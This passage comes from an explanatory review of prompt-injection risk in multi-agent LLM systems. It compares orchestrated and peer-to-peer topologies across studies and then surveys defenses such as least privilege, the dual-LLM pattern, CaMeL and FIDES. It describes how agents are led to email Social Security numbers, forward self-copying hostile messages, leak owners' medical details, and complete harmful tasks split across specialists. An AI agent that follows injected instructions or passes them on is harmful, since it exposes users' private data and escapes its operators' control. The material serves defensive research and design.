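|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 | 16% to 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 mini | 14 to 16 | 6 to 9 | 11% to 12% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84, no success, 250 | No success | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success | 0% |

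Upgrading only the orchestrator prevented less than half of the successful attacks. Upgrading only the workers prevented nearly all of them.

The labels for the two roles match the paper's explanation of the result, so they are probably not swapped. The labels for the attacker's knowledge are more doubtful because, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator, the attack worked better when the attacker knew less about the database, contrary to the general pattern in the main results. The two sets of figures in that row may have been swapped, or the technical details in the better-informed version may have made the attack easier for Claude Sonnet 4 to recognize. Either way, the weak workers made the system much more vulnerable than the weak orchestrator did.

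The paper's explanation is that the weak worker, GPT-4.1 mini running the SQL agent, restated the injected instruction in its own words as part of its reply. The orchestrator saw only this paraphrase, which looked like part of a normal report. Claude Sonnet 4 could recognize these injections when it read them directly from the database, but the paraphrase had removed the signs that gave them away. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model responds more to a passage's style than to its label.

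Paraphrasing also hampers defenses that inspect messages between agents. A filter between the SQL agent and the orchestrator can check only the cleaned-up version, while a filter on the database's output checks the original. Naik and colleagues recommend monitoring every step, including each exchange between agents, but didn't test this. Anthropic favors inspecting tool results as they arrive, partly because little evidence remains afterwards. Once a hostile result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful call that the agent was authorized to make.

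The mixed-model test changed both workers at once, which makes its result harder to interpret. When the SQL agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so did the notification agent, which might have refused to email a list of Social Security numbers even if the SQL agent had been fooled. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the logs show that the SQL agent itself identified the injections. Changing one worker at a time would show how much of the protection came from each.

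### More agents, but the same entry point

Naik and colleagues also ran the attack on smaller and larger systems. The smallest was an SQL agent that talked directly to the user. The next added an orchestrator, the main setup added the notification agent, and the largest added two more workers, a report writer and a calendar manager. The two smaller systems can't send email, so the attacker's goal in those was to copy the private data into the public table.

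The table gives the range of *E* across database sizes when the attacker doesn't know the layout.

| Model | SQL agent alone (copying) | Orchestrator and SQL agent (copying) | With notification agent (email) | With two more workers (email) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 to 42 | 8 to 13 | 7 to 9 | 6 to 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 to 39 | 24 to 62 | 14 to 20 | 33 to 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167 to 250 | 42 to 63 | 34 to 56 | 28 to 56 |
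| o4-mini | 250, or no success | 225 to 500 | No success | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | 78 to 500 | No success | No success |

The attacker's goal changes between the second and third systems, so a difference between them could come from the goal rather than the number of agents. The fair comparisons are between the two systems where the goal was copying and between the two where it was email.

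Adding an orchestrator usually made copying easier, even though it introduces a second model that could notice the attack. Counting both versions of the injections, *E* was lower with an orchestrator in 23 of 30 comparisons, although a few of these differences amount to only one or two successful runs. The paper doesn't explain this. One possibility is that an SQL agent on its own can only reply to a user who has asked a single question, whereas an orchestrator may answer the reply with a further instruction, which the SQL agent then treats as coming from its user. The orchestrator's system prompt does tell it to follow up when a worker's reply is unclear. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, because it was harder to attack with an orchestrator when the attacker didn't know the layout.

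Adding the report and calendar workers had little effect on the attack's success rate with GPT-4.1 mini and roughly halved it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither worker reads the public table or is designed to send data outside the company, so they gave the attacker no new entry point and no obvious new way to extract data. The result suggests that the number of agents matters less than how many of them read untrusted content. But Naik and colleagues didn't test a system with a second worker that reads such content, or one in which the workers can talk to each other.

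Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record in the main setup evidently depended on what the attacker was asking for. The model did much worse when the goal was copying. If the attacker knew the layout, it leaked the data about once in every 9 to 12 queries with an orchestrator, and once in every 10 to 15 without one. The injections were worded almost the same as in the email tests, where none succeeded. In one logged example, the SQL agent treated the injection as an obstacle to answering the question and tried to work around it, without identifying it as an attack. Naik and colleagues hypothesize that the model's training may have taught it to recognize phishing attempts that involve a suspicious email address.

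These copying attacks are the clearest case of one worker being enough. The SQL agent needs no help from another agent because it can read the private table and write to the public one, which unprivileged users can see. A read-only database login would have blocked this route, whichever model the SQL agent used.

### How often orchestrators act on a bad worker's reply

All five models date from 2025, and newer ones generally resist injections better. It is less clear that newer orchestrators have become good at overruling a worker that has gone wrong. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* tested this with eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, on 1,890 tasks. Each orchestrator had four subagents, one with a risky goal in its private instructions. The orchestrator couldn't change any files itself, so harm could happen only through a subagent it had authorized.

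The orchestrator still acted on a subagent's risky reply in 72.0% of cases on average when another subagent's evidence contradicted it. In the same coding harness, the rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 92.0% for Kimi-K3. Other subagents are therefore not much of a safeguard, even when one of them notices the problem.

The 72% figure covers only a minority of runs, because 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any reply when orchestrators could choose how many subagents to consult. The risk spread in 28.6% of the broader set of tasks in which at least one subagent returned an unsafe response. Making the orchestrator consult all four subagents reduced that rate by only about five percentage points, partly because some of the additional replies supported the risky one.

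The timing of the correction mattered more. When the orchestrator had consulted all four subagents and contradicting evidence was available, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. A late correction would help even less with a data leak, because nobody can recall an email that has reached the attacker.

Like Mallick and colleagues' experiments, this benchmark starts with a worker that is already compromised, so it doesn't measure how easily an injection could take one over. OMNI-LEAK measures the whole route, from a line in a database to an email in the attacker's inbox. Its results support the claim that whether an attack gets started depends largely on the worker that reads untrusted content. When Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the attack with each agent protected by CaMeL, it failed in all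 five trials.

OMNI-LEAK provides much less evidence about the size of the damage. Every successful run in the main setup ended in the same theft, and no run began with a compromised orchestrator, so the study can't show whether an attacker could do more from there than from a worker. The email theft also required the orchestrator's cooperation. The size of the theft depended on two permissions that a designer could have restricted, the SQL agent's access to every Social Security number and the notification agent's ability to email any address.

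It is also unclear how closely the test system resembles those that companies use. One version of the paper's abstract calls it representative of industry use, and another calls it representative of "a likely future use case". If a company's SQL agent could see only the records needed for each question, the same injection would expose far less data, even if the agent followed it just as often.

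## Whether peer-to-peer systems spread an attack further than orchestrated ones

In OMNI-LEAK, the SQL agent's hostile request had to pass through the orchestrator before it could reach the agent that sends email. In a peer-to-peer system, a compromised agent can send a request directly to any other agent, and if one refuses, it can try another.

One argument that peer-to-peer systems spread an attack further is that they have more routes between agents. In a star, the only route between two workers goes through the orchestrator. In a full mesh of six agents, any two are joined by 65 routes that don't pass through the same agent twice. If one of the agents in between refuses to forward anything hostile, 16 of those routes remain, including the direct one, whereas an orchestrator that does the same closes the only route between workers in a star.

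One filter at the orchestrator covers everything that workers pass to each other, but a peer-to-peer system needs a filter on every link or inside every agent. Workers under an orchestrator also have only one legitimate source of instructions, so they can at least treat orders from anyone else as suspicious. Peer-to-peer agents routinely take requests from each other, so they can't reject one just because of who sent it.

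### Messages that pass themselves on

In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari showed that hostile text could copy itself from agent to agent like a computer virus. Each agent that followed the text also forwarded it, so the attacker needed to reach only one agent. The attack worked even in systems where agents didn't see all of each other's messages. They also proposed tagging messages that come from other agents, which reduced the spread when combined with existing safeguards. The models they used are several generations old, so the paper matters mostly for having established the idea.

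Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a later test on an internal platform. More than 100 agents, running GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5, had spent weeks there posting in forums, messaging each other and trading on behalf of people. The researchers sent a single hostile message to one agent in a test group of six, and it reached all six. Each agent disclosed private data belonging to the person it worked for, picked another agent and forwarded the message. The message then returned to the first agent and circulated for over 12 minutes, until the agents reached their limits on actions. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, billed to the victims. (A later post by Microsoft Research gives the spread as more than 100 agents, but the original account has six.)

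In another of these tests, the attacker asked one agent to find out about a second agent's setup. The first agent rewrote this short request as a friendly questionnaire, and the second answered with its owner's medical schedule and preferred pharmacy. Nothing in the questionnaire pointed to the attacker. Microsoft Research notes that this pattern is visible only to someone who can trace messages across the whole network, which no single agent can do. An orchestrator might have been able to trace the messages that passed through it.

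Warnings spread over the same links. One agent's statement about privacy became a top post on the forum, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. In an orchestrated system, a worker's warning reaches the other workers only if the orchestrator passes it on. The tests don't show how much the warnings helped overall. They show that an injection can spread through a group of peers, but they didn't include an orchestrated system, so they don't show whether it would have done less harm in one.

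### A bottleneck between the first agent and the rest

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of connecting the same team of six coding agents. The agents shared a workspace and a list of programming tasks, and one of them was compromised from the start. In the fully connected version, the compromised agent could message all five others. In the other version, it could message only one agent, which could message the rest, much as a worker in a star network can reach other workers only through the orchestrator.

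The compromised agent's system prompt gave it an ideology, such as a devotion to whales or a belief that AI should dominate humans, and a drive to spread it. The agent's only tool was messaging. After 30 turns, the researchers counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology.

Far fewer agents adopted the ideology when the team had a bottleneck, because it usually didn't spread past the second agent. This is fairly direct evidence that extra links help an attack spread. But the researchers had refined the messages through many rounds of automated trial and error on the fully connected team, so some of the difference is probably because the messages suited that team better. Messages refined on the team with the bottleneck might have crossed it more often.

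The experiment also measured whether agents adopted an ideology, which isn't what most attackers want. The harmful ideologies spread less well than the benign ones. When the belief in AI dominance did spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, they went as far as sending a network command in only 1 of 20 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt that belief.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested longer chains of brief meetings. In each meeting, two agents exchange messages and then lose their context, so the ideology survives only if the new host has written it into its own files. If each meeting passes the ideology on with probability *p*, it spreads exponentially once each infected agent meets more than about 1/*p* others, or five if *p* is 0.2. An agent on an open network can easily meet that many, whereas a worker in a star deals with one orchestrator.

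Some ideologies lasted through ten meetings, but many changed because agents reworded and softened them. A belief can survive some rewording, but an instruction to send records to a particular address fails if any agent along the way gets the address wrong. The count of 65 may therefore overstate how useful long routes are to a thief.

Peer networks can also have hubs, since some agents attract more contacts than others. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, measured how unsupported claims spread among six agents over five rounds of discussion. The worst topology was a scale-free network, in which a few agents have most of the links. Its reproduction number was 1.21, compared with 1.08 in the main results without a defense. A false claim keeps spreading if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. These claims were mistakes rather than attacks, but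 the results suggest that "peer-to-peer" is too broad a category, because a network without an orchestrator can still depend heavily on one or two agents.

### Peers who can each refuse

The counterargument is that an orchestrator can hide a harmful purpose from its workers, because each sees only its own part of the task. A peer that sees the whole task can recognize the purpose and refuse.

Peers can also outvote a compromised agent. In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a study of biased decisions in five-agent systems, the fully connected and mesh networks decide by majority vote, while one designated agent makes the final decision in the star, chain and cycle. An attacker would have to sway three of the five agents to win a vote, but only the designated agent in the other networks. Voting does little to prevent a data leak, though, if any agent can send an email without a vote.

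*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument about refusal with 13 configurations. One was a single agent with all the tools. Six were stars that differed in how the orchestrator delegated work and how finely it divided the tools. Two were a chain and a mesh, each with four specialized agents. The other four were versions of the star and mesh in which agents could see more of their own or each other's history.

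The researchers tested these configurations on existing sets of harmful requests in three environments: 100 tasks for a web browser, 160 for writing malicious code and 44 for operating a desktop computer. The user made every harmful request directly. Each run had one of four outcomes: the system refused while planning, an agent refused after receiving its part of the work, the agents took some harmful action without finishing, or they completed the harmful task. The researchers also measured how many ordinary tasks each system completed.

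The table shows the main results for GPT-4o. The star, chain and mesh all have four specialists, and their agents keep their histories private.

| Environment | Measure | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Refused while planning | 75% | 45% | 53% | 78% |
| Browser | Harmful task completed | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Browser | Ordinary tasks completed | 92.9% | 97.6% | 95.2% | 81.0% |
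| Code | Refused while planning | 84.4% | 25.6% | 8.1% | 33.1% |
| Code | Harmful task completed | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Code | Ordinary tasks completed | 58% | 48% | 56% | 54% |
| Desktop | Refused while planning | 68.2% | 63.6% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| Desktop | Harmful task completed | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |
| Desktop | Ordinary tasks completed | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The browser results fit the argument well. In one example, the user asked for an email that impersonated a vendor to obtain confidential project details. GPT-4o refused when working alone. In the star, the orchestrator told one specialist to fill in the address, the subject and the text, then told another to click "send", and none of them refused. Each specialist started with an empty history and saw only the orchestrator's latest instruction. Hagag and colleagues suggest the mesh did better because its agents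 could see the goal.

The chain was the worst on code by a wide margin. Its agents worked in a fixed order of design, coding, review and testing, and the researchers think a malicious request looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. The star completed 28 tasks out of 160 and the mesh 33, a gap that chance could easily explain. The desktop figures are even less certain, at two, four, seven and six tasks out of 44.

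So the mesh was clearly safer than the star in only one environment, and there the star's poor result depended as much on how it divided the work as on its shape. The star completed 38% of harmful browser tasks when the orchestrator split the work between two specialists, but only 5%, fewer than the mesh, when it handed the whole plan to one executor. A company could therefore keep the star and remove much of this risk by giving workers larger pieces of the task.

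The safer mesh also completed fewer ordinary tasks in the browser, at 81.0%. Letting its agents see one another's full history raised this to 97.6%, while harmful completions rose only from 7% to 8%, so the drop was avoidable. The desktop tests can't show a similar drop, because GPT-4o could do almost none of the ordinary tasks in any configuration.

With stronger models, the differences between topologies mostly shrank or disappeared. GPT-5.4 completed 3% of harmful browser tasks in the star and none in the chain or mesh, and at most 1.2% of harmful coding tasks in any topology. On the desktop, it completed 11.4% of harmful tasks (five tasks) alone and in the chain, and 6.8% (three tasks) in the star and mesh. Claude Sonnet 4 completed slightly more harmful tasks in the browser mesh (5%) than in the star (1%). Among the weaker models, Qwen3-VL repeated GPT-4o's pattern, with 37% in the star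 and 20% in the mesh, but Llama 70B did about equally badly in both.

Scoring errors may also explain some of these differences. After correcting the mistakes they had found, Hagag and colleagues checked a tenth of the remaining logs and disagreed with the automated judge on 7% of them. With that much disagreement, a difference of two or three points is meaningless.

### What changes when the user is innocent

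Hagag and colleagues tested only malicious users, and they list indirect prompt injection among the threats they did not study. This matters because most of the mesh's advantage in the browser came from refusals at the planning stage. When an outsider injects the hostile text, the user's request is harmless, so there is nothing to refuse during planning. The attack appears later, in a tool result or a message from another agent.

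A rough way to allow for this is to exclude the tasks that each system refused while planning and use the published GPT-4o figures to calculate how often it completed the rest.

| Harmful tasks completed, of those not refused while planning | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 40% | 56% | 34% | 32% |
| Code | 60% | 24% | 46% | 31% |
| Desktop | 14% | 25% | 47% | 46% |

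The mesh still looks better than the star in the browser, but worse on code and on the desktop. The comparison is inexact because a system that refuses more tasks at the start is left with a different set, probably the less obviously harmful ones. But the comparison does show that the headline result of 7% against 31% shouldn't be assumed to hold for injection attacks.

Seeing the whole task could still help peers notice an attack. An agent that knows the user asked for a summary of a web page has some reason to question a request to delete a file. A specialist in a star lacks that reason because it hasn't seen the user's request. But the peer would have to question a message from another agent it trusts, and that message may well describe the deletion as part of the job. None of these tests measured whether peers question such messages.

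### An indirect injection in five topologies

The one large comparison that uses indirect injection is *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025). Liang, Yin and colleagues placed hostile content in web pages and files and tried to get an agent with no outside contact to act on it. That agent could write files and run commands, but it took requests only from other agents. The attack therefore had to take over an agent that read outside content and then spread through the team to the target.

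The researchers arranged each of three frameworks (Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL) as a star, a tree, a chain, a ring and a mesh, and used three models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They ran each combination of settings 50 times, for a total of 9,000 runs. Half of the attacks were meant to cause a harmless diversion, such as inspecting an unrelated file, and half were meant to cause real damage, such as deleting files. The table averages the published success rates across frameworks and models.

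| Topology | Harmless diversion | Harmful action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 67% | 61% | 64% |
| Tree | 65% | 57% | 61% |
| Ring | 61% | 53% | 57% |
| Chain | 59% | 49% | 54% |
| Mesh | 55% | 48% | 51% |

The case against peer-to-peer systems implies the opposite. Liang and colleagues explain that a hub relays a hostile instruction with little loss, while agents in a chain or mesh have longer and more varied exchanges, and so more chances to reword the instruction or filter it out. The agents that read outside content followed the injection in about 76% of runs on average. If that rate was the same in every topology, then once those agents had followed the injection, the attack succeeded about 85% of the time in the star and 68% in the mesh.

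The attack was designed for systems of this kind, and the attacker first worked out how the agents were connected by sending the system ordinary queries. Without that knowledge, the success rate for harmful actions on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 fell to about 7% in the star and 4% in the mesh. An attacker who knew the connections but took the shortest route did almost as well as the original attacker in the tree, chain and ring, but the overall success rate fell from 64% to 46% in the star and from 51% to 25% in the mesh. The mesh was therefore considerably safer than the star against an attacker who had not adapted to it, but only somewhat safer against one who had.

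However, the mesh was only partly connected. In the researchers' example, the shortest route from the captured agent to its target has three links, compared with one in a full mesh and two between workers in a plain star. Compared with a star, the instruction had to pass through more agents that might refuse or garble it. The result may be due more to that distance than to the absence of an orchestrator.

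The paper's own model of how contamination spreads supports this reading. Let *T*ⱼ(*t*) be the degree to which agent *j* is contaminated at step *t*, from 0 to 1. An agent's exposure depends on the average contamination of all the agents it hears from:

*I*ᵢ(*t*) = (average of *T*ⱼ(*t* − 1) over the agents that *i* hears from)ᵖ

*T*ᵢ(*t*) = *T*ᵢ(*t* − 1) + (1 − *T*ᵢ(*t* − 1)) × *I*ᵢ(*t*)

The exponent *p* (unrelated to the probability *p* in the experiments on ideologies) is greater than 1, so it weakens faint signals. In this model, an agent's clean neighbors dilute a hostile message. They have no such effect in the epidemic model that Xie and colleagues used, where one infected neighbor is equally dangerous whether or not the others are clean.

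Even with dilution, the model predicts that contamination spreads more slowly in a star than in a full mesh. If one worker in a team of six is fully contaminated and *p* is 1.4, a value the researchers used, the contamination of each other worker after three steps is about 0.14 in a star and 0.47 in a full mesh. The star is slower because the hostile message has to contaminate the orchestrator first, and the orchestrator also receives messages from four clean workers. Liang and colleagues found that the model matched their tests fairly well, but it would reverse their ranking of star and mesh if every peer were linked to every other.

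The choice of model also made about as much difference as the topology. Average success ranged from 50% on GPT-4o to 66% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 51% to 64% across topologies. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) concludes that the structure of the pipeline matters much more than the model, based on success rates that differed by up to 0.07 between models and by 0.25 between types of attack. But comparing types of attack on the same pipeline doesn't show how rearranging it would affect success rates.

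Two older attacks had fooled single agents into clicking on malicious pop-ups or giving wrong answers in 37% to 77% of runs, but they never got any of the three multi-agent frameworks to do something harmful, such as delete a file. In the case that Liang and colleagues examined, the browsing agent fell for the attack, but the instruction went no further. Dividing work among agents seems to offer some protection against attacks that weren't designed for teams, whatever the team's structure.

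### Shared memory as another set of links

A diagram of who may message whom can leave out an important channel. If all agents read the same history or write to the same files, an injection can move between two agents that never exchange a message. Xie and colleagues class AutoGen as a mesh because every message goes into a shared state that all participants see. Triedman and colleagues' attack on a team with no orchestrator succeeded for a similar reason.

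Sharing histories can also help agents notice an attack. Hagag and colleagues compared private histories with a full shared history, again with GPT-4o and malicious users. The table gives the proportion of harmful tasks completed.

| Environment | Star, private | Star, shared | Mesh, private | Mesh, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 31% | 33% | 7% | 8% |
| Code | 17.5% | 23.8% | 20.6% | 15.0% |
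| Desktop | 9.1% | 9.1% | 13.6% | 18.2% |

Sharing seems to have helped only in the mesh on code, where agents refused more often after seeing each other's work. The desktop mesh did worse by two tasks. On browser tasks in a star, sharing raised harmful completions from 35% to 45% for Llama 70B and lowered them from 3% to 1% for GPT-5.4. A plausible explanation is that more context helps a model do what it already tends to do, including refuse.

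Memory can also preserve hostile text from an indirect injection after the original page or message is gone. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested this on single agents. In one set of tests, where the model managed its own memory with a tool, the stronger of two attacks planted a false memory almost every time on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant. Memories meant to cause an action were harder to plant than those meant to change the model's general behavior.

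Shared memory may also be difficult to clean. In the experiments in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), toxic text entered a system and the agents summarized it into memory. The effect on later agents was strongest in chains and weaker where the system branched widely. Even in a branching tree, memories that a toxicity classifier rated as clean had a small but statistically clear effect on what agents wrote afterwards. Inspecting the stored text would have missed this effect. The study tested toxic language with GPT-4o mini, and a precise instruction to steal data might not survive being summarized.

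Orchestrated systems have this problem too. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, point out that a new subagent may receive memory from the agent that created it, including any malicious instructions stored there. A compromised parent can therefore pass the compromise to workers created after the attack. Cutting the links between workers doesn't prevent this if each starts with a copy of the contaminated memory.

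### The comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments compares a plain star with a full mesh under indirect injection while keeping everything else equal. Liang and colleagues come closest, but their tests varied distance and topology together. Hagag and colleagues controlled the tools and roles more carefully but used the wrong kind of attacker for this question. Papadopoulos and colleagues compromised the first agent through its system prompt, so they did not test how an injection gets in.

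A better experiment would keep the models, tools and permissions the same and put the hostile text in the same place, such as a database record that one worker reads. The tool that the attacker needs would always belong to a different worker. The experiment would vary only the links, comparing a star, a full mesh and a sparse mesh in which the two workers are two links apart, as they are in the star. If the attack succeeded more often in the full mesh than in the star, but not in the sparse mesh, the shorter distance between the workers would be the likely reason. If it succeeded more often in both meshes, the orchestrator would seem to be filtering out some attacks.

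Each topology should also be tested with and without a shared history, and with and without giving every agent the user's original request. Otherwise the test would compare a mesh whose agents see everything with a star whose workers see almost nothing, and any difference could come from what the agents know rather than how they are linked. The comparison should also account for the star's orchestrator, an extra model that might catch the attack.

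The researchers would need two sets of attacks. One would be identical in every topology. They would adapt the other to each topology, with equal effort for each, because the results for the mesh show how much adapting an attack can change the answer.

Besides success rates, the researchers should record whether the first worker followed the injection, how many other agents acted on it, and how many records left the system or files were lost. A mesh might stop more attacks than a star but lose more data in those that succeed. The researchers would also need to report how much ordinary work each system completed, since a team that fails at most tasks will also fail at many of the attacker's.

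With current models, such an experiment would have to be large. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 430 independent runs per topology to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 10% rate, and about 2,300 to distinguish 1% from 2%. Repeated runs of the same few injections wouldn't be independent, so most of the effort would go into writing enough different attacks.

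## The view that permissions and isolation matter more than topology

Designers who hold this view assume that some agent will eventually follow a hostile instruction, so they decide in advance what each agent can read, change and send. In a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Anthropic (2026) argues that it is more useful to ask how much damage a compromised model could do than whether an attacker can compromise it. A model that followed an injection on a machine full of files and stored passwords would do far more damage than one that followed the same injection in a closed environment with few tools.

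Better models follow injected instructions less often, but they still sometimes do. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar compares the situation to corporate security a decade ago, when defenders stopped expecting to block all malware and began to limit what it could reach.

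The damage a compromised agent can cause depends on both topology and permissions. The links between agents determine which others will carry out its requests, and those agents can do only what their tools and credentials allow. Rearranging the links therefore can't add a capability that no agent has. Topology matters when the capabilities an attack needs are divided among several agents.

Permissions also can't stop an agent from misusing the powers they grant, which is probably why Paul and Nandy's limits on tools didn't stop every attack on coordination.

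### Least privilege and separate credentials

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task requires. A designer can restrict which tools an agent has and what each tool can reach. Anthropic points out that an agent that reads email may not need to read all of it, and one that makes payments may not need to be able to pay just anyone. Narrowing a tool can also make an attack less likely, because the agent then reads less text from strangers.

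In OMNI-LEAK, a login that could read only the public table would have been enough to answer the users' questions about departments, and it would have given the attacker no private data to steal.

Such limits require separate credentials. If all the agents share one login, it has to cover everything any of them needs, and an attacker who takes over the least important agent gets all of that access. Separate logins raise the question of whose permissions apply when one agent gives another a task. The second agent might use its own, the first agent's, or some combination. If it delegates part of the task again, it might or might not pass on the first agent's credentials. Anthropic considers this question largely unsolved and expects the answer to vary between systems.

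Designers can also keep passwords and keys away from the agent. McKerchar describes two ways to do this. In the simpler one, the agent writes a request to an outside service and a separate program adds the key. A compromised agent can still address the request to the attacker's server, and the program will send the key there. In the stricter one, the agent only chooses a tool and fills in its parameters, and the separate program builds the request in a fixed form. This prevents the agent from leaking the key, but the agent can still misuse the tool, and it can't use any service that has no defined tool.

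### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Some permissions are much more dangerous in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three. (Simon Willison is the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection".)

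Willison's examples include a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub. It could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could publish text in proposed code changes. He has collected dozens of similar flaws in products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route through which data could leave, but no vendor can do this for users who combine tools from different sources.

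Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise the agent, or the agent has to be checked in some other reliable way. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything.

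An email assistant can follow the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, by working in a test environment with no real data, or by sending only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Meta also allows an agent to change its capabilities partway through a session, for instance by browsing the web first and then giving up outside communication before it opens internal systems. Any hostile text from the web would still be in the agent's context, so the agent would presumably also have to lose the ability to change those systems.

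Both rules are written for single agents, and a team can break them even if each member complies. In OMNI-LEAK, neither worker had all three abilities, but the orchestrator connected the two workers. A designer therefore has to count an agent's own abilities together with those of every agent that will carry out its requests, directly or through others. Starting a worker with an empty context doesn't help if another agent then passes it the hostile text.

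### The dual-LLM pattern

A more ambitious approach lets a system keep all three abilities but separates the model that reads untrusted text from the model that acts. Security engineers call this privilege separation. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a privileged model with the tools and a quarantined model with none. A controller, which is ordinary software and not a language model, passes material between them.

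Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the notes from Monday's meeting and email a summary to a colleague, Priya, whose address the user supplies.

1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the notes. The controller fetches them, stores them under the name VAR1, and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the notes to the quarantined model.
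4. The quarantined model writes the summary. The controller stores it as VAR2 and again reports only the name.
5. The privileged model asks to email VAR2 to Priya. The controller puts in the text and sends the message.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to send them elsewhere, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything. The controller may pass on the quarantined model's answer itself only if it can verify that the answer is harmless, as it can when the answer is a choice from a fixed list of categories. The fixed list of failure reasons in Mallick and colleagues' Kaer works the same way.

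Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker could still use hostile text to persuade the user to copy private data somewhere unsafe.

The pattern has another gap when the user doesn't supply the address. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and a hostile line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model still carries out its plan, which was to send the document to whatever address the notes contained.

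### CaMeL: a plan written as code

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and proposed CaMeL to close it. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it finishes the program before any tool returns a result.

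A custom interpreter then runs the program. To extract a fact from untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address. The interpreter tracks which values came from which others. Each value carries labels, called capabilities, that record its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a set of policies.

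Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. A policy might allow email only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address is already on the user's list, the system sends the document. If the quarantined model returned an unfamiliar address, the system can request the user's confirmation before sending it.

The first protection that CaMeL provides is control-flow integrity, which means that only trusted information determines what tool calls the system can make and in what order. Peters-Gill and colleagues define it in terms of a plan fixed in advance. In simplified notation, if the privileged model writes the program *π* from the request and the tool descriptions alone, then

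tool calls = *π*(*r*₁, *r*₂, …)

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the results that the tools return. An attacker may control some of the results but can't rewrite *π*. The policies add a second protection by restricting which data may go where within the plan.

The attacker can still choose between options already in the plan. If the program copies in the finance team whenever the notes mention a budget, a false line about a budget will trigger that extra email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation of control-flow integrity.

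CaMeL also can't guarantee that a permitted message is true. In the first example, the user chose Priya as the recipient and asked for a summary of the notes, so a policy would normally allow the email. A hostile line in the notes could still add a decision that nobody made, or new bank details for a supplier, to the summary. A policy could require approval for every message that contains untrusted text, but then the user would have to approve every summary. The risk is greater if the recipient is another agent that treats the message as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-CaMeL addresses this case.

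### Checking each step as it comes

CaMeL's planner has to anticipate everything its program will need. In some other designs, the agent chooses one step at a time, and each step is checked before it happens.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES that labels everything the agent reads. One label records whether the data is trustworthy, and another records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a text based on both:

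{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

One untrusted email makes the agent's whole context untrusted, and a policy can then forbid the agent from emailing anyone outside the company. An agent under such a policy could lose most of its useful powers after reading a single message. FIDES reduces this problem by storing a result unread in a variable if reading it would change the context's label. When the agent needs to know something about the contents, a quarantined model answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker may be able to turn a yes into a no but can't fit a new instruction into the answer.

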